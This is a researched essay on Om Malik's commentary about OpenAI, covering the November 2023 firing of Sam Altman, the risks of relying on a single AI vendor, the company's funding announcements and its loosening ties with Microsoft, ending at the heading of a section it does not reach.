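# Om Malik on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the 2023 board crisis

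## Om Malik, OpenAI and the essays

Om Malik (1966–2026) was a technology writer and venture investor in San Francisco. Between January 2023 and the spring of 2026 he wrote short pieces about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of them appeared on his own site, om.co. They range from a note of a few sentences to full essays such as *Eat Your Words*, on the alarming language Altman has used about AI. Malik died at Stanford Hospital on 24 June 2026, as his family announced on the site in *Om Malik, 1966-2026*.

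The pieces are mostly about business. Malik asked who was paying for OpenAI, whether the announced money existed, whether the products belonged together, and what would happen to everyone who depended on the company if it ran into trouble. He hardly discusses the technical problem of making AI systems safe.

### A reporter who became an investor

Malik grew up in Delhi, took a degree in chemistry and moved to New York in the early 1990s. On his site's About page, he listed editorial jobs at Forbes.com, Red Herring and Business 2.0. He covered the dot-com boom for Forbes, according to the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Om Malik About Tech's History and Future*. A telecommunications bubble grew at the same time. Carriers borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for traffic that took years to arrive, and some booked revenue by selling capacity to one another. Malik wrote a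 book about it, *Broadbandits: Inside the $750 Billion Telecom Heist*. He had therefore seen one industry build ahead of demand and collapse before AI companies began announcing enormous construction plans.

In 2001 he started GigaOm as a one-person technology blog. The venture firm True Ventures later gave him the money to turn it into a media and research company. He was the first founder the firm backed, according to True Ventures' *Remembering Our Friend Om Malik*. GigaOm closed in March 2015. Malik had joined True as a venture partner in 2008, after a heart attack. True Ventures says he became a partner in 2014 and in 2020 became partner emeritus, an honorary title for someone who has stepped back.

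Malik never quite stopped reporting after he left daily journalism. In *Om*, a warm obituary, the blogger John Gruber (2026), a friend of 20 years, remarks on how unusual it was that Apple kept inviting Malik to its events with a media badge. In February 2026 Malik said he had been the first to report that OpenAI and Meta were competing to hire the developer of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Besides writing on om.co, he published his longer technical pieces in CrazyStupidTech, a newsletter he produced with the journalist Fred Vogelstein. They included a breakdown of the chipmaker Nvidia's 2026 developer conference.

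Throughout his OpenAI pieces, Malik examines the company as an investor would, unlike most reporters. When OpenAI announced a funding round, he checked the regulatory filings to see what the investors had committed to pay. The filings led him to revise a post based on the headline figure, in *$110 Billion in Name Only* (Malik, 2026). He also compared the terms of Amazon's proposed investment with Microsoft's, calculating on 27 February 2026 that Amazon was paying roughly 16 times as much per percentage point of OpenAI, without getting a share of revenue or exclusive rights to the technology (Malik, 2026).

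The price half of that comparison is weaker than it sounds. Microsoft began investing when OpenAI had almost no revenue and might have failed, and early investors in any company that succeeds get a cheaper stake than late ones. The half about contractual rights holds up better, since Amazon could have bargained for them at any price. The comparison is typical of Malik's vantage point, which makes him good at noticing who got which terms. It also inclines him to judge OpenAI as an investment, by its revenue, discipline and rivals, and to leave aside whether the founders of a charity should have let it become one.

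The investments Malik lists on his About page include no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer of large AI models. The closest is his seat as a board observer at System, a data and machine-learning company in New York. He had already sold his best-known angel investment, in the messaging company Slack. But the list covers only companies he oversaw or backed personally, and True's funds hold many others. Former partners in venture firms also commonly keep a share of the profits from funds raised in their time. It seems unlikely that he had a direct financial interest in OpenAI's success or failure, but he may well have had an indirect interest in some AI start-up.

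In *OpenAI and the announcement economy*, Malik (2026) described himself as "a hundred percent a believer in our transition to the new AI world". In a newsletter that March, *What To Read This Weekend*, Malik (2026) said he believed AI would become the new way of interacting with information. He tended to see it as the latest layer of something he had covered since the early 1990s, and *How AI Is Changing the Network(s)* placed it on a continuum with the early internet, the cloud and mobile phones. In May 2026, in *What to read this weekend*, Malik (2026) conceded that he wrote "a bit too much about AI" and complained that OpenAI made news for the wrong reasons and that Anthropic was turning into the boy who cried wolf.

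### From charity to company

Malik assumed his readers knew OpenAI's history, and his essays are hard to follow without it. Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with the stated aim of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. Donations could not cover the cost of its research, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled this arm and could dismiss the chief executive. Its directors owed their duty to the mission and had no obligation to make investors richer.

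Outsiders found the arrangement puzzling from the start. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a history of the industry's search for revenue published by the AI Now Institute, opens with a public interview from spring 2019. The journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI meant to make money. She called the company "so amorphous" but said "it is a business."

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made OpenAI's business side much harder to overlook. A year later the nonprofit board fired Altman, who returned within days. In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The nonprofit continues as the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large stake in the company and the right to appoint its directors. Headlines about OpenAI "ditching" its nonprofit roots are therefore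 slightly exaggerated, though the cap on investors' returns is gone.

Musk had left the board in 2018. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had given money to support. When the suit first appeared, Stratechery, the business newsletter, predicted that Musk would probably lose because there was no contract to breach, but added that the case showed how far OpenAI had moved from where it began. Musk did lose, but for a different reason. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, a jury found on 18 May 2026 that his claims were filed after the legal deadline. OpenAI therefore won without a finding on whether it had betrayed its purpose. By then Musk was also a competitor, since his company SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI for customers and capital.

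Malik wrote about the October 2025 change in a post on what Microsoft's quarterly accounts disclosed about its stake in OpenAI, and he treated it as a question of bookkeeping. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the reorganization, a smaller share than before, but over nine months it recorded $5.9 billion of net gains on the investment, compared with a $2.7 billion loss in the same period a year earlier. Malik explained that OpenAI's implied value had risen faster than Microsoft's percentage had fallen. That is broadly right, since a holder whose share drops from 30 percent to 27 percent comes out ahead if the company's value rises by more than a ninth. The accounting is narrower than his phrase "booked the markup" suggests. Under its accounting method, Microsoft records a gain when new investors pay more per share than the value at which it carries its own shares, but it does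 not revalue the rest of its stake to the market price. No essay by Malik on the Musk trial, or on whether OpenAI was right to stop being a plain nonprofit, has turned up.

### Reading the numbers

Most of Malik's arguments lean on a few financial terms.

A company's *valuation* is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for part of it. On 31 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a round of $122 billion in committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion "post money", meaning with the new money included. If all of that money buys new shares, the investors get 122/852, or about 14 percent, of the company, and OpenAI was worth $730 billion before the round. Two weeks earlier Malik had called it an $840 billion company. Both figures add the round to the same $730 billion, but the round stood at $110 billion when he wrote and grew by $12 billion before it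 closed.

When investors buy a smaller share of a company, their purchase is a weaker test of the price it implies for the whole. In November 2026, after Malik's death, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put the company's value at $1.25 trillion, based on investors buying less than one percent of it.

*Annualized revenue* is recent revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a full year. OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month in March 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026). Twelve times that is $24 billion, close to the $25 billion annualized figure that Malik used that month. Because OpenAI is growing so fast, this figure is well above its revenue over the previous twelve months, and it doesn't measure profit. In February 2026 Malik wrote that OpenAI's $1.4 trillion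 in announced commitments came to more than a hundred times its revenue. That is true only if revenue was under $14 billion, so he must have used a past year's sales. The same commitments are 56 times the $25 billion annualized figure, which is still an extraordinary ratio but about half the one he gave.

An *IPO* (initial public offering) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. It obliges the company to publish detailed accounts and lets early investors turn paper gains into cash. Briefly's *Immediately After Ditching Its Nonprofit Roots* quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who said, in the week of the October 2025 reorganization, that an IPO was "not our focus". On 8 June 2026 the company said it had confidentially filed draft papers for one but had not fixed a date, Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported. Malik assumed that an IPO was coming in nearly everything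 he wrote about OpenAI in 2026.

### The essays in order

- **January 2023.** "OpenAI is not open", a short note recommending someone else's criticism of the company.
- **November 2023.** An essay written within about a day of Altman's firing. The software developer Manton Reece picked out its main warning, of a "foundational risk in placing all bets on a single entity" (Reece (2023) posted the passage on 18 November).
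- **May 2025.** Two essays, from the month in which OpenAI bought the hardware start-up of Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer. In "Why did OpenAI buy Jony Ive & Co", Malik called the $6.5 billion deal for a company of 55 people the biggest acquihire in Silicon Valley's history, that is, a purchase made mainly to obtain the staff.
- **2 February 2026.** "OpenAI and the announcement economy", on huge deals that do their work by being announced.
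- **17 March 2026.** Malik (2026), in *OpenAI Has New Focus (on the IPO)*, reads the company's sudden talk of focus as a message to the bankers who will price its shares.
- **About 31 March 2026.** An essay on the $122 billion round, from which Reece (2026) quoted a passage about OpenAI closing its video app, Sora. It is probably the piece called "OpenAI: The Fix Is In", which Malik (2026), in *What To Read This Weekend*, summed up as an account of circular financing and of funds sold to small investors.
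- **April 2026.** "Eat Your Words", on Altman's call for calmer language about AI after years of using the other kind.

Malik wrote only a handful of pieces in the first three years, then at least eleven posts on OpenAI or its backers between the start of February and the start of May 2026. The posts not listed here covered the debts of OpenAI's investor SoftBank, the guaranteed returns OpenAI was offering private-equity firms, and its purchase of the media company TBPN. His writing on OpenAI therefore largely describes a company getting ready to sell shares. He wrote it in a hurry, posting several times a week and sometimes correcting himself in public.

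"OpenAI is not open" is the earliest and slightest of the items. In it Malik urged people to read a "very thoughtful counter take" by the songwriter David Lowery, whose name he spelled "Lowry", and said that it raised "powerful and valid points". Lowery, of the bands Camper Van Beethoven and Cracker, has campaigned for years over what internet companies pay musicians. Malik repeated none of Lowery's points and added none of his own, although his title sounds like an accusation. The name OpenAI had signalled an intention in 2015 to publish research freely, and by 2023 the company kept its leading models to itself. Malik also linked, in brackets, to the journalist Tom Krazit on why Microsoft, then reportedly about to invest $10 billion, had to pay a premium.

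The note shows that Malik sympathized with a critic of OpenAI when much of Silicon Valley was infatuated with the company. The criticism was Lowery's, and Malik took no position in the note on openness, copyright or the nonprofit. He made his first real argument about OpenAI ten months later, when its board fired Altman.

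## The November 2023 firing and the risk of relying on one company

At noon in San Francisco on Friday, 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published at once, they said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered them in their duties. They gave no example. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

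By Sunday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft along with colleagues. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees sided with Altman, signing a letter that threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and in 2026 he testified that he had changed sides to try to save the company from destruction, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). On Tuesday night OpenAI announced Altman's return under a new board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

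Microsoft had been serious about its offer. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk lawsuit, found that by Saturday evening Microsoft had papers ready for a new subsidiary to house the OpenAI team. Nadella later confirmed an estimate that hiring everyone would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they would have given up.

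### The argument of "Foundational Risks of OpenAI"

Malik published his essay on the Saturday, when Murati was still in charge and nobody knew how the affair would end. There were plenty of blow-by-blow accounts already. Malik, in *Foundational Risks of OpenAI*, asked what the firing meant for everyone who had built on the company. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Countless companies have built features, products and whole businesses on OpenAI's models.
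2. OpenAI can fall into crisis without warning. Even Microsoft, with $13 billion committed, reportedly heard the news 60 seconds ahead.
3. If OpenAI unravelled, Microsoft would probably survive, but many smaller companies might not.
4. Companies should therefore plan for "resilience". They can start with OpenAI and keep using it, but they should also invest in open-source models and look beyond any single vendor, "whether it's OpenAI or Anthropic".

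The foundational risk is the danger described in the middle two steps. Malik tells investors to ask their startups about "resilience", which he doesn't define but evidently uses to mean the ability to keep a product running when its supplier fails.

The 60-second figure was slightly unfair to the board. Murati called Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, according to the filings that GeekWire read. That is still too little time to protect a $13 billion investment, so the difference doesn't affect the argument.

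It is more doubtful that a crisis at OpenAI would cause the products built on it to fail, since a company can lose its chief executive and keep its servers running. The danger to customers came from the staff revolt. Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that OpenAI might be unable to provide a reliable service without most of its employees. Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted the rival company Anthropic over the weekend, and that others approached Google Cloud and the startup Cohere. One founder told Business Insider, in a remark Fortune repeated, that his company had chosen OpenAI for "its perceived stability".

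Some of those customers were considering alternatives that might not have reduced their reliance on one company. The founder who had wanted stability was thinking of moving to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but its main attraction was OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI would still have been the supplier. Anthropic was a real alternative, but OpenAI's remaining directors were talking to it about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed those talks in court, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). If the merger had gone through, a company that had just added Anthropic as its second vendor would again have depended on a single vendor.

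Malik thought the shake-up was in many ways "a good thing", because it would make people plan. He had no idea what would happen to OpenAI, but he expected Altman and Brockman to rebound, "perhaps to even greater heights". His prediction about Altman soon proved right, as Altman had his job back three days later. In this essay, Malik doesn't express the suspicion of Altman as a storyteller that runs through his later pieces.

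### Facebook, Zynga and Dropbox

Malik argued that betting on a single company is an old mistake, citing the startups that had built games and apps on Facebook's platform. He wrote that Facebook was the only real winner and that a few others, such as the games company Zynga, "nearly succeeded".

These developers suffered because Facebook was strong. It decided how many users saw their games, and in 2011 it began requiring games to take payment in its own currency, keeping 30 percent. In November 2023, OpenAI's customers worried instead that their supplier would collapse. Customers in that position need a substitute that works within days. Dependence on a dominant supplier calls for bargaining power and a direct relationship with one's own customers. A second vendor helps somewhat, since the threat to leave restrains prices, but it can't stop a rich supplier from launching a competing product.

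The Facebook comparison fits the AI market of 2026 better than it fitted that weekend. In June 2026 Nadella warned in a post that a few large models could capture most of the value in AI and leave little for the companies that rely on them. Javaid Sofi, who analysed the post for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, agreed that companies should be able to switch models. He added that Microsoft has an interest in saying so, because it sells the cloud services that all the models run on.

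Malik also cited Zynga and Dropbox as companies that grew up on Amazon's cloud and then moved to their own infrastructure. But both left when it suited them, and Dropbox spent years on the move, while OpenAI's customers had a weekend. Files are also much easier to move than AI products, since a file is the same on any disk but two language models give different answers to the same instructions. Zynga is a strange example because it gave up its own data centres in 2015 and went back to Amazon. For a company with uneven demand, renting from one large supplier can be the better choice, even after trying the alternative.

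### What it costs to be able to switch

Malik never put a dollar figure on resilience. As an illustration, two imaginary startups each take in $10,000 a day selling contract summaries to law firms. The first has written its instructions, answer formats and error handling around a single OpenAI model. The second has put its own software between its product and the model. It also keeps a few hundred contracts with lawyer-approved summaries, and every month it runs those contracts through another provider's model to see what goes wrong.

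One Friday the OpenAI model stops responding. The startup with the software layer switches to another model and loses one day's sales, worth $10,000. The other startup has to choose a replacement, rewrite its instructions and test the new model to find which liability clauses it misses. That takes three weeks and costs the startup $210,000.

Suppose the software layer and the monthly tests cost $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year. They save $200,000 in a stoppage, so they pay for themselves only if the chance of one is at least 30 percent a year. That is a high threshold, and a young company with six months of cash could reasonably skip the expense. But if the three-week stoppage also drives away a fifth of the customers for a year, which costs another $730,000, the saving rises to $930,000 and the precautions pay for themselves at a yearly risk of about 6.5 percent.

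So the advice suits companies with customers who would leave and not come back, and it is premature for many others. Malik allows for this, since he tells people to start with OpenAI and says that companies "with larger ambitions" need more than one vendor. But he makes the change sound easier than it is. Models behave differently and use different formats, as Sofi notes, so even a company with a software layer has to test and rebuild. Sofi recommends keeping data and tests in portable formats and trying the alternatives often enough "to keep the option real".

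### The board's reasons

Malik began his essay with a comparison to earthquakes and went on to treat the firing as a natural disaster, something to prepare for rather than explain. He didn't mention the nonprofit or its directors' duty to the mission, and he didn't ask why the directors had acted or whether safety was a factor.

This weakens even the business argument. According to the board's announcement, most of the directors were independent and held no shares. Anyone choosing a supplier in early 2023 could have learned that a few people with no money at stake could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. The risk was therefore partly foreseeable, and it was specific to OpenAI's structure. A customer could have responded by adding another vendor, as Malik advised, or by choosing a vendor with a more ordinary board.

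Other commentators began with OpenAI's structure. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* attributed the firing largely to the company's "convoluted, multitiered" arrangement. On this reading, the crisis tested whether a charity could control a company that investors and staff wanted to keep growing, and the article's title strongly implies that the charity failed. Whether a charity can control such a company is a harder question than Malik's, and keeping a backup vendor doesn't answer it.

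Evidence of the directors' reasoning came out slowly. The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firing followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors hadn't expected to destabilize the company, and that they acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It judged that they had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. The findings on haste are damaging to the old board and seem well supported by what happened. The other findings call for some caution, because the committee belonged to the board that took over when Altman returned, and OpenAI released only a summary.

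At the 2026 trial, the former directors described the breakdown in more detail. Toner said there was no single cause and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Sutskever confirmed that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said this conduct was not conducive to any grand goal, including safe artificial general intelligence. Sutskever now runs a competing company, but his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to Reuters, so he stood to lose a lot of money by hurting it. Altman denied the accusation and called himself honest and trustworthy.

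McCauley came closest to explaining how safety figured in the firing. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that the nonprofit structure worked only if management kept the board informed, and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Altman said the board had discussed a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a research preview using existing technology, though he accepted that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

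WilmerHale and McCauley can both be right. The directors may have had no particular dangerous product in mind but still believed they would hear about one too late to stop it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert on nonprofits, testified that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. By that standard the directors were entitled to act, but it is little help in judging whether they acted well. They lost within five days, and Microsoft then had a say in who replaced them. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, though he testified that the board could have ignored him.

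### How Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties

Malik wondered whether Microsoft had considered the danger of relying on OpenAI, and Nadella had done so by April 2022. As Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to IBM's decision to let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, after which Microsoft became the more powerful company. On the witness stand he described the investment as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In 2022 he feared that OpenAI would grow too strong, as the supplier did in Malik's Facebook example, but he seems to have given less thought to the risk that it might collapse over a weekend.

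OpenAI once changed cloud suppliers freely. It ran its early research on Amazon's cloud and moved to Azure in 2016. In 2017 it took a project to Google after Microsoft refused to provide the computing at a loss. That freedom ended in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for exclusive cloud rights and a licence to sell OpenAI's technology. Bill Gates had argued that Microsoft should build AI in-house instead. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021, and $10 billion in January 2023.

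Three days after the essay on foundational risk, with Altman's future still unsettled, Malik (2023) asked in *Even After Freaky Friday, Microsoft is Still the AI King* how Microsoft could have invested $13 billion "without any significant downside protection". He was annoyed that no television host had asked Nadella this. He argued that Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a showcase for Azure and a way to unsettle Google, and was in too much of a hurry to insist on control. He slightly overstated the lack of control, because the 2019 deal had given Microsoft an effective veto over mergers, dissolution and changes of structure. But Microsoft had no seat on the board and no say over who ran the company, which was the power it needed when the board fired Altman.

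Malik nevertheless concluded that Nadella had protected Microsoft against every outcome, since Altman would need a cloud provider wherever he went. Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* went further and called the hiring announcement "a phenomenal outcome for Microsoft". Nadella later said in a deposition that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing". It would have cost $25 billion, nearly twice what Microsoft had already invested. Malik's awkward question has held up better than either verdict. He does not appear to have written about Altman's return.

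Both companies have since done roughly what Malik recommended. Under terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, Microsoft gained the right to pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners. OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Exclusivity ended on 27 April 2026. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). In June, Microsoft presented seven models of its own.

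The lesson of November 2023 probably doesn't explain all of this. Malik noticed that Microsoft was adding other companies' models before the firing, and OpenAI needed more computing than one cloud could comfortably supply. The end of exclusivity protects customers against trouble at Azure, but not against trouble at OpenAI.

### A model that nobody can withdraw

The clearest case so far of leading models disappearing from the market resulted from government action, not a boardroom dispute. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models were unavailable for nineteen days, close to the three weeks in the example of the two startups.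 Customers who could switch to another company's model, or to an older Anthropic model, were much better off than those who couldn't.

But the government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI did. Two American vendors are exposed to the same regulator, so adding a second one protects a customer less than it seems to. This is a better argument for open-weight models than the one Malik gave, which was mainly that open source had always been "a catalyst for positive change" over the long term. Once a company has downloaded a model's weights, it can keep running its copy even if the maker collapses or is ordered to shut the model off. Malik didn't discuss the safety concern this raises, which is that nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

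Open-weight models are also far more capable than when he recommended them. In 2023 customers looking for one were considering Meta's Llama 2. The best are now Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. Amazon released an American one, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Ergo failed more than twice as often, which matters a great deal for difficult programming but perhaps very little for a backup that has to summarize contracts for three weeks. Most companies would still have to rent the computers to run it, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 63 percent of the cloud market, according to Sofi.

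## Announcements and talk of danger as ways to raise money

By 2026 Malik was writing less about what OpenAI's failure would do to its customers and more about how it raised the money to keep going. "OpenAI and the announcement economy", from February, and "Eat Your Words", from April, both argue that investors in a young industry have little profit to go on, so they value a company by the story its leaders tell, and the leaders have every reason to make that story bigger. In February Malik was writing about enormous deals, and in April about warnings that AI might end the world.

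### The announcement economy

Malik uses the phrase for a market in which companies benefit from announcing a huge deal whether or not it closes. Two companies announce a very large figure, journalists put it in their headlines, and the share price rises. If the deal later shrinks, the companies have already had the publicity and the higher price. Malik tied this to what he called his "velocity" doctrine, the view that the fastest information now wins, no matter who vouches for it, and a figure of $100 billion spreads faster than the conditions attached to it.

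His main example was a deal between OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. On 22 September 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the two had signed a letter of intent, which is usually not binding. OpenAI would build data centres with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, roughly the peak electricity demand of New York City. Nvidia intended to invest "up to $100 billion" in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. The companies expected the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026 and hoped to settle the details within weeks. Nvidia, worth some $4.3 trillion, saw its shares rise about 4 percent, a gain of about $170 billion, which was more than the entire investment.

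Ten weeks later Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that there was still no definitive agreement, according to *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (Roytburg, 2025). She added that the company's sales outlook excluded the deal. On 30 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had privately criticized OpenAI's lack of business discipline. Huang called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense". A day later he told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*). By early March Nvidia had invested about $30 billion instead. Huang said the full amount was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public, according to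 *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg, 2026).

Malik published on 2 February, in the middle of this, and didn't accuse anyone of lying. He pointed out that the original press release had already disclosed that the letter was nonbinding, that the money would come gradually, and that the first computing was a year away. He was right, and some readers had noticed in September. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shows Us The Money*, observed that the details were not final, "which means the deal isn't done". But Malik also wrote that the deal "was never real", which is harder to defend, because a nonbinding plan can still be sincere. The Journal's report of doubts inside Nvidia is consistent with the company having meant what it announced and later changed its mind.

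The rise in Nvidia's shares is also weaker evidence than Malik suggests. Analysts had estimated that the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue. Nvidia keeps about half its revenue as profit, which would be $250 billion, so a gain of $170 billion makes sense if investors gave the whole plan a two-in-three chance. That is generous for a letter of intent, but investors who had ignored the terms might have paid more. Malik also does not distinguish the gain to Nvidia's shareholders from the benefit to OpenAI. OpenAI had no public shares, so it could benefit only by looking stronger to private investors, who negotiate at length and can ask to see the contracts.

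By the summer of 2026, after Malik's death, news of a larger deal could lower a company's share price. In July, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day after reports that it might guarantee as much as $250 billion of the costs of an OpenAI data centre campus in Ohio. Investors worried that Nvidia was paying for demand for its own chips, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). In August, Nvidia signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion, and this time it disclosed a binding obligation in a regulatory filing.

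Concern about circular financing began before the Ohio deal. In 2025 New Street Research estimated that OpenAI would spend $35 on Nvidia chips for every $10 that Nvidia invested in it, a figure Mowshowitz quoted. Malik had good reason to be suspicious, because he had seen similar deals in the telecoms bubble. But the resemblance is limited, since OpenAI's chips are in use and outside customers pay for what they produce.

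### Stargate and the $1.4 trillion

Malik also reminded readers of Stargate, the $500 billion plan for AI data centres that OpenAI, SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced beside President Trump in January 2025. He called it "great theater" and the capital behind it "far murkier". By September 2025, OpenAI said it had named enough sites to cover more than $400 billion of spending over three years. The named sites made the plan more concrete than the announcement had, but they didn't show who would pay for it. Malik didn't estimate how much money investors had committed, so his charge is difficult to check.

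He was more exact about OpenAI's commitments as a whole. His claim that the $1.4 trillion came to more than a hundred times revenue is correct for 2025, when OpenAI took in $13 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station WDEZ. But OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said that annualized revenue passed $20 billion during the year, which would make the ratio 70.

Neither ratio is a very good measure, because both compare spending over an unstated number of years with a single year's sales. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* that, less than three weeks after Malik's essay, OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 and expected revenue of more than $280 billion in that year. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) calculated that this spending came to $120 billion a year and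 noted that the $1.4 trillion had come with no timeline. Perhaps the other $800 billion falls after 2030. Even so, $120 billion is about nine times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so a fairer comparison still supports Malik's alarm. His suspicion of the $1.4 trillion figure seems even better supported, since OpenAI replaced it so soon with one less than half the size.

### The money that arrived

Malik wrote that whether a deal closes is "almost irrelevant". He also complained that journalists were repeating rumours of $30 billion from SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon "without much interrogation". On 27 February OpenAI announced exactly those sums, along with $30 billion from Nvidia, and by the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion.

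OpenAI called this "committed capital" and did not describe the conditions in its announcement. GeekWire found them in Amazon's filings. Amazon owed $15 billion by 31 March. It could buy the other $35 billion of shares whenever it liked, but had to do so only after an IPO or a milestone that the companies blacked out of the public version. If neither happened, the obligation would lapse at the end of 2028. It would also lapse if the companies' unpublished collaboration agreement ended.

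On the day the round closed, 29 percent of it was conditional. SoftBank's share was firmer, but it had not all been paid either. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* sets out three payments of $10 billion, on the first day of April, July and October. Including the two later payments and Amazon's $35 billion, OpenAI had announced but not yet received $55 billion, or 45 percent of the round. Malik had revised his post on the round when he read the filings, and his caution was fair.

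But most of the outstanding money soon came in. Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion by 31 July, although OpenAI had not gone public, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. It didn't explain why. SoftBank made its July payment on time and borrowed the full $10 billion, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). These payments are the best reply to Malik's essay. Nvidia's $100 billion shrank by about 70 percent, but Amazon paid its full $50 billion within about five months. Part of that money will go back to Amazon, since OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy another $100 billion of its cloud services over eight years.

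Malik thought Altman "understands this game better than almost anyone", meaning that Altman knows how a large number shapes what investors expect. He gave no example of Altman misdescribing a deal. He was judging Altman's skill as a storyteller, with some distaste, and he rated Huang at least as highly, comparing him to Miles Davis. Gruber was much harsher. In Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Announces $122 Billion Additional ‘Committed Capital’*, he compared OpenAI's $852 billion valuation with Walmart's $980 billion. Walmart made a profit of $22 billion in 2025, while OpenAI forecast that it would lose $111 billion between 2024 and 2029. Gruber thought OpenAI would most likely end up in the history books next to Enron. Enron's executives falsified its accounts, though, and neither Gruber nor Malik presents evidence of anything like that at OpenAI.

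### Fear and funding

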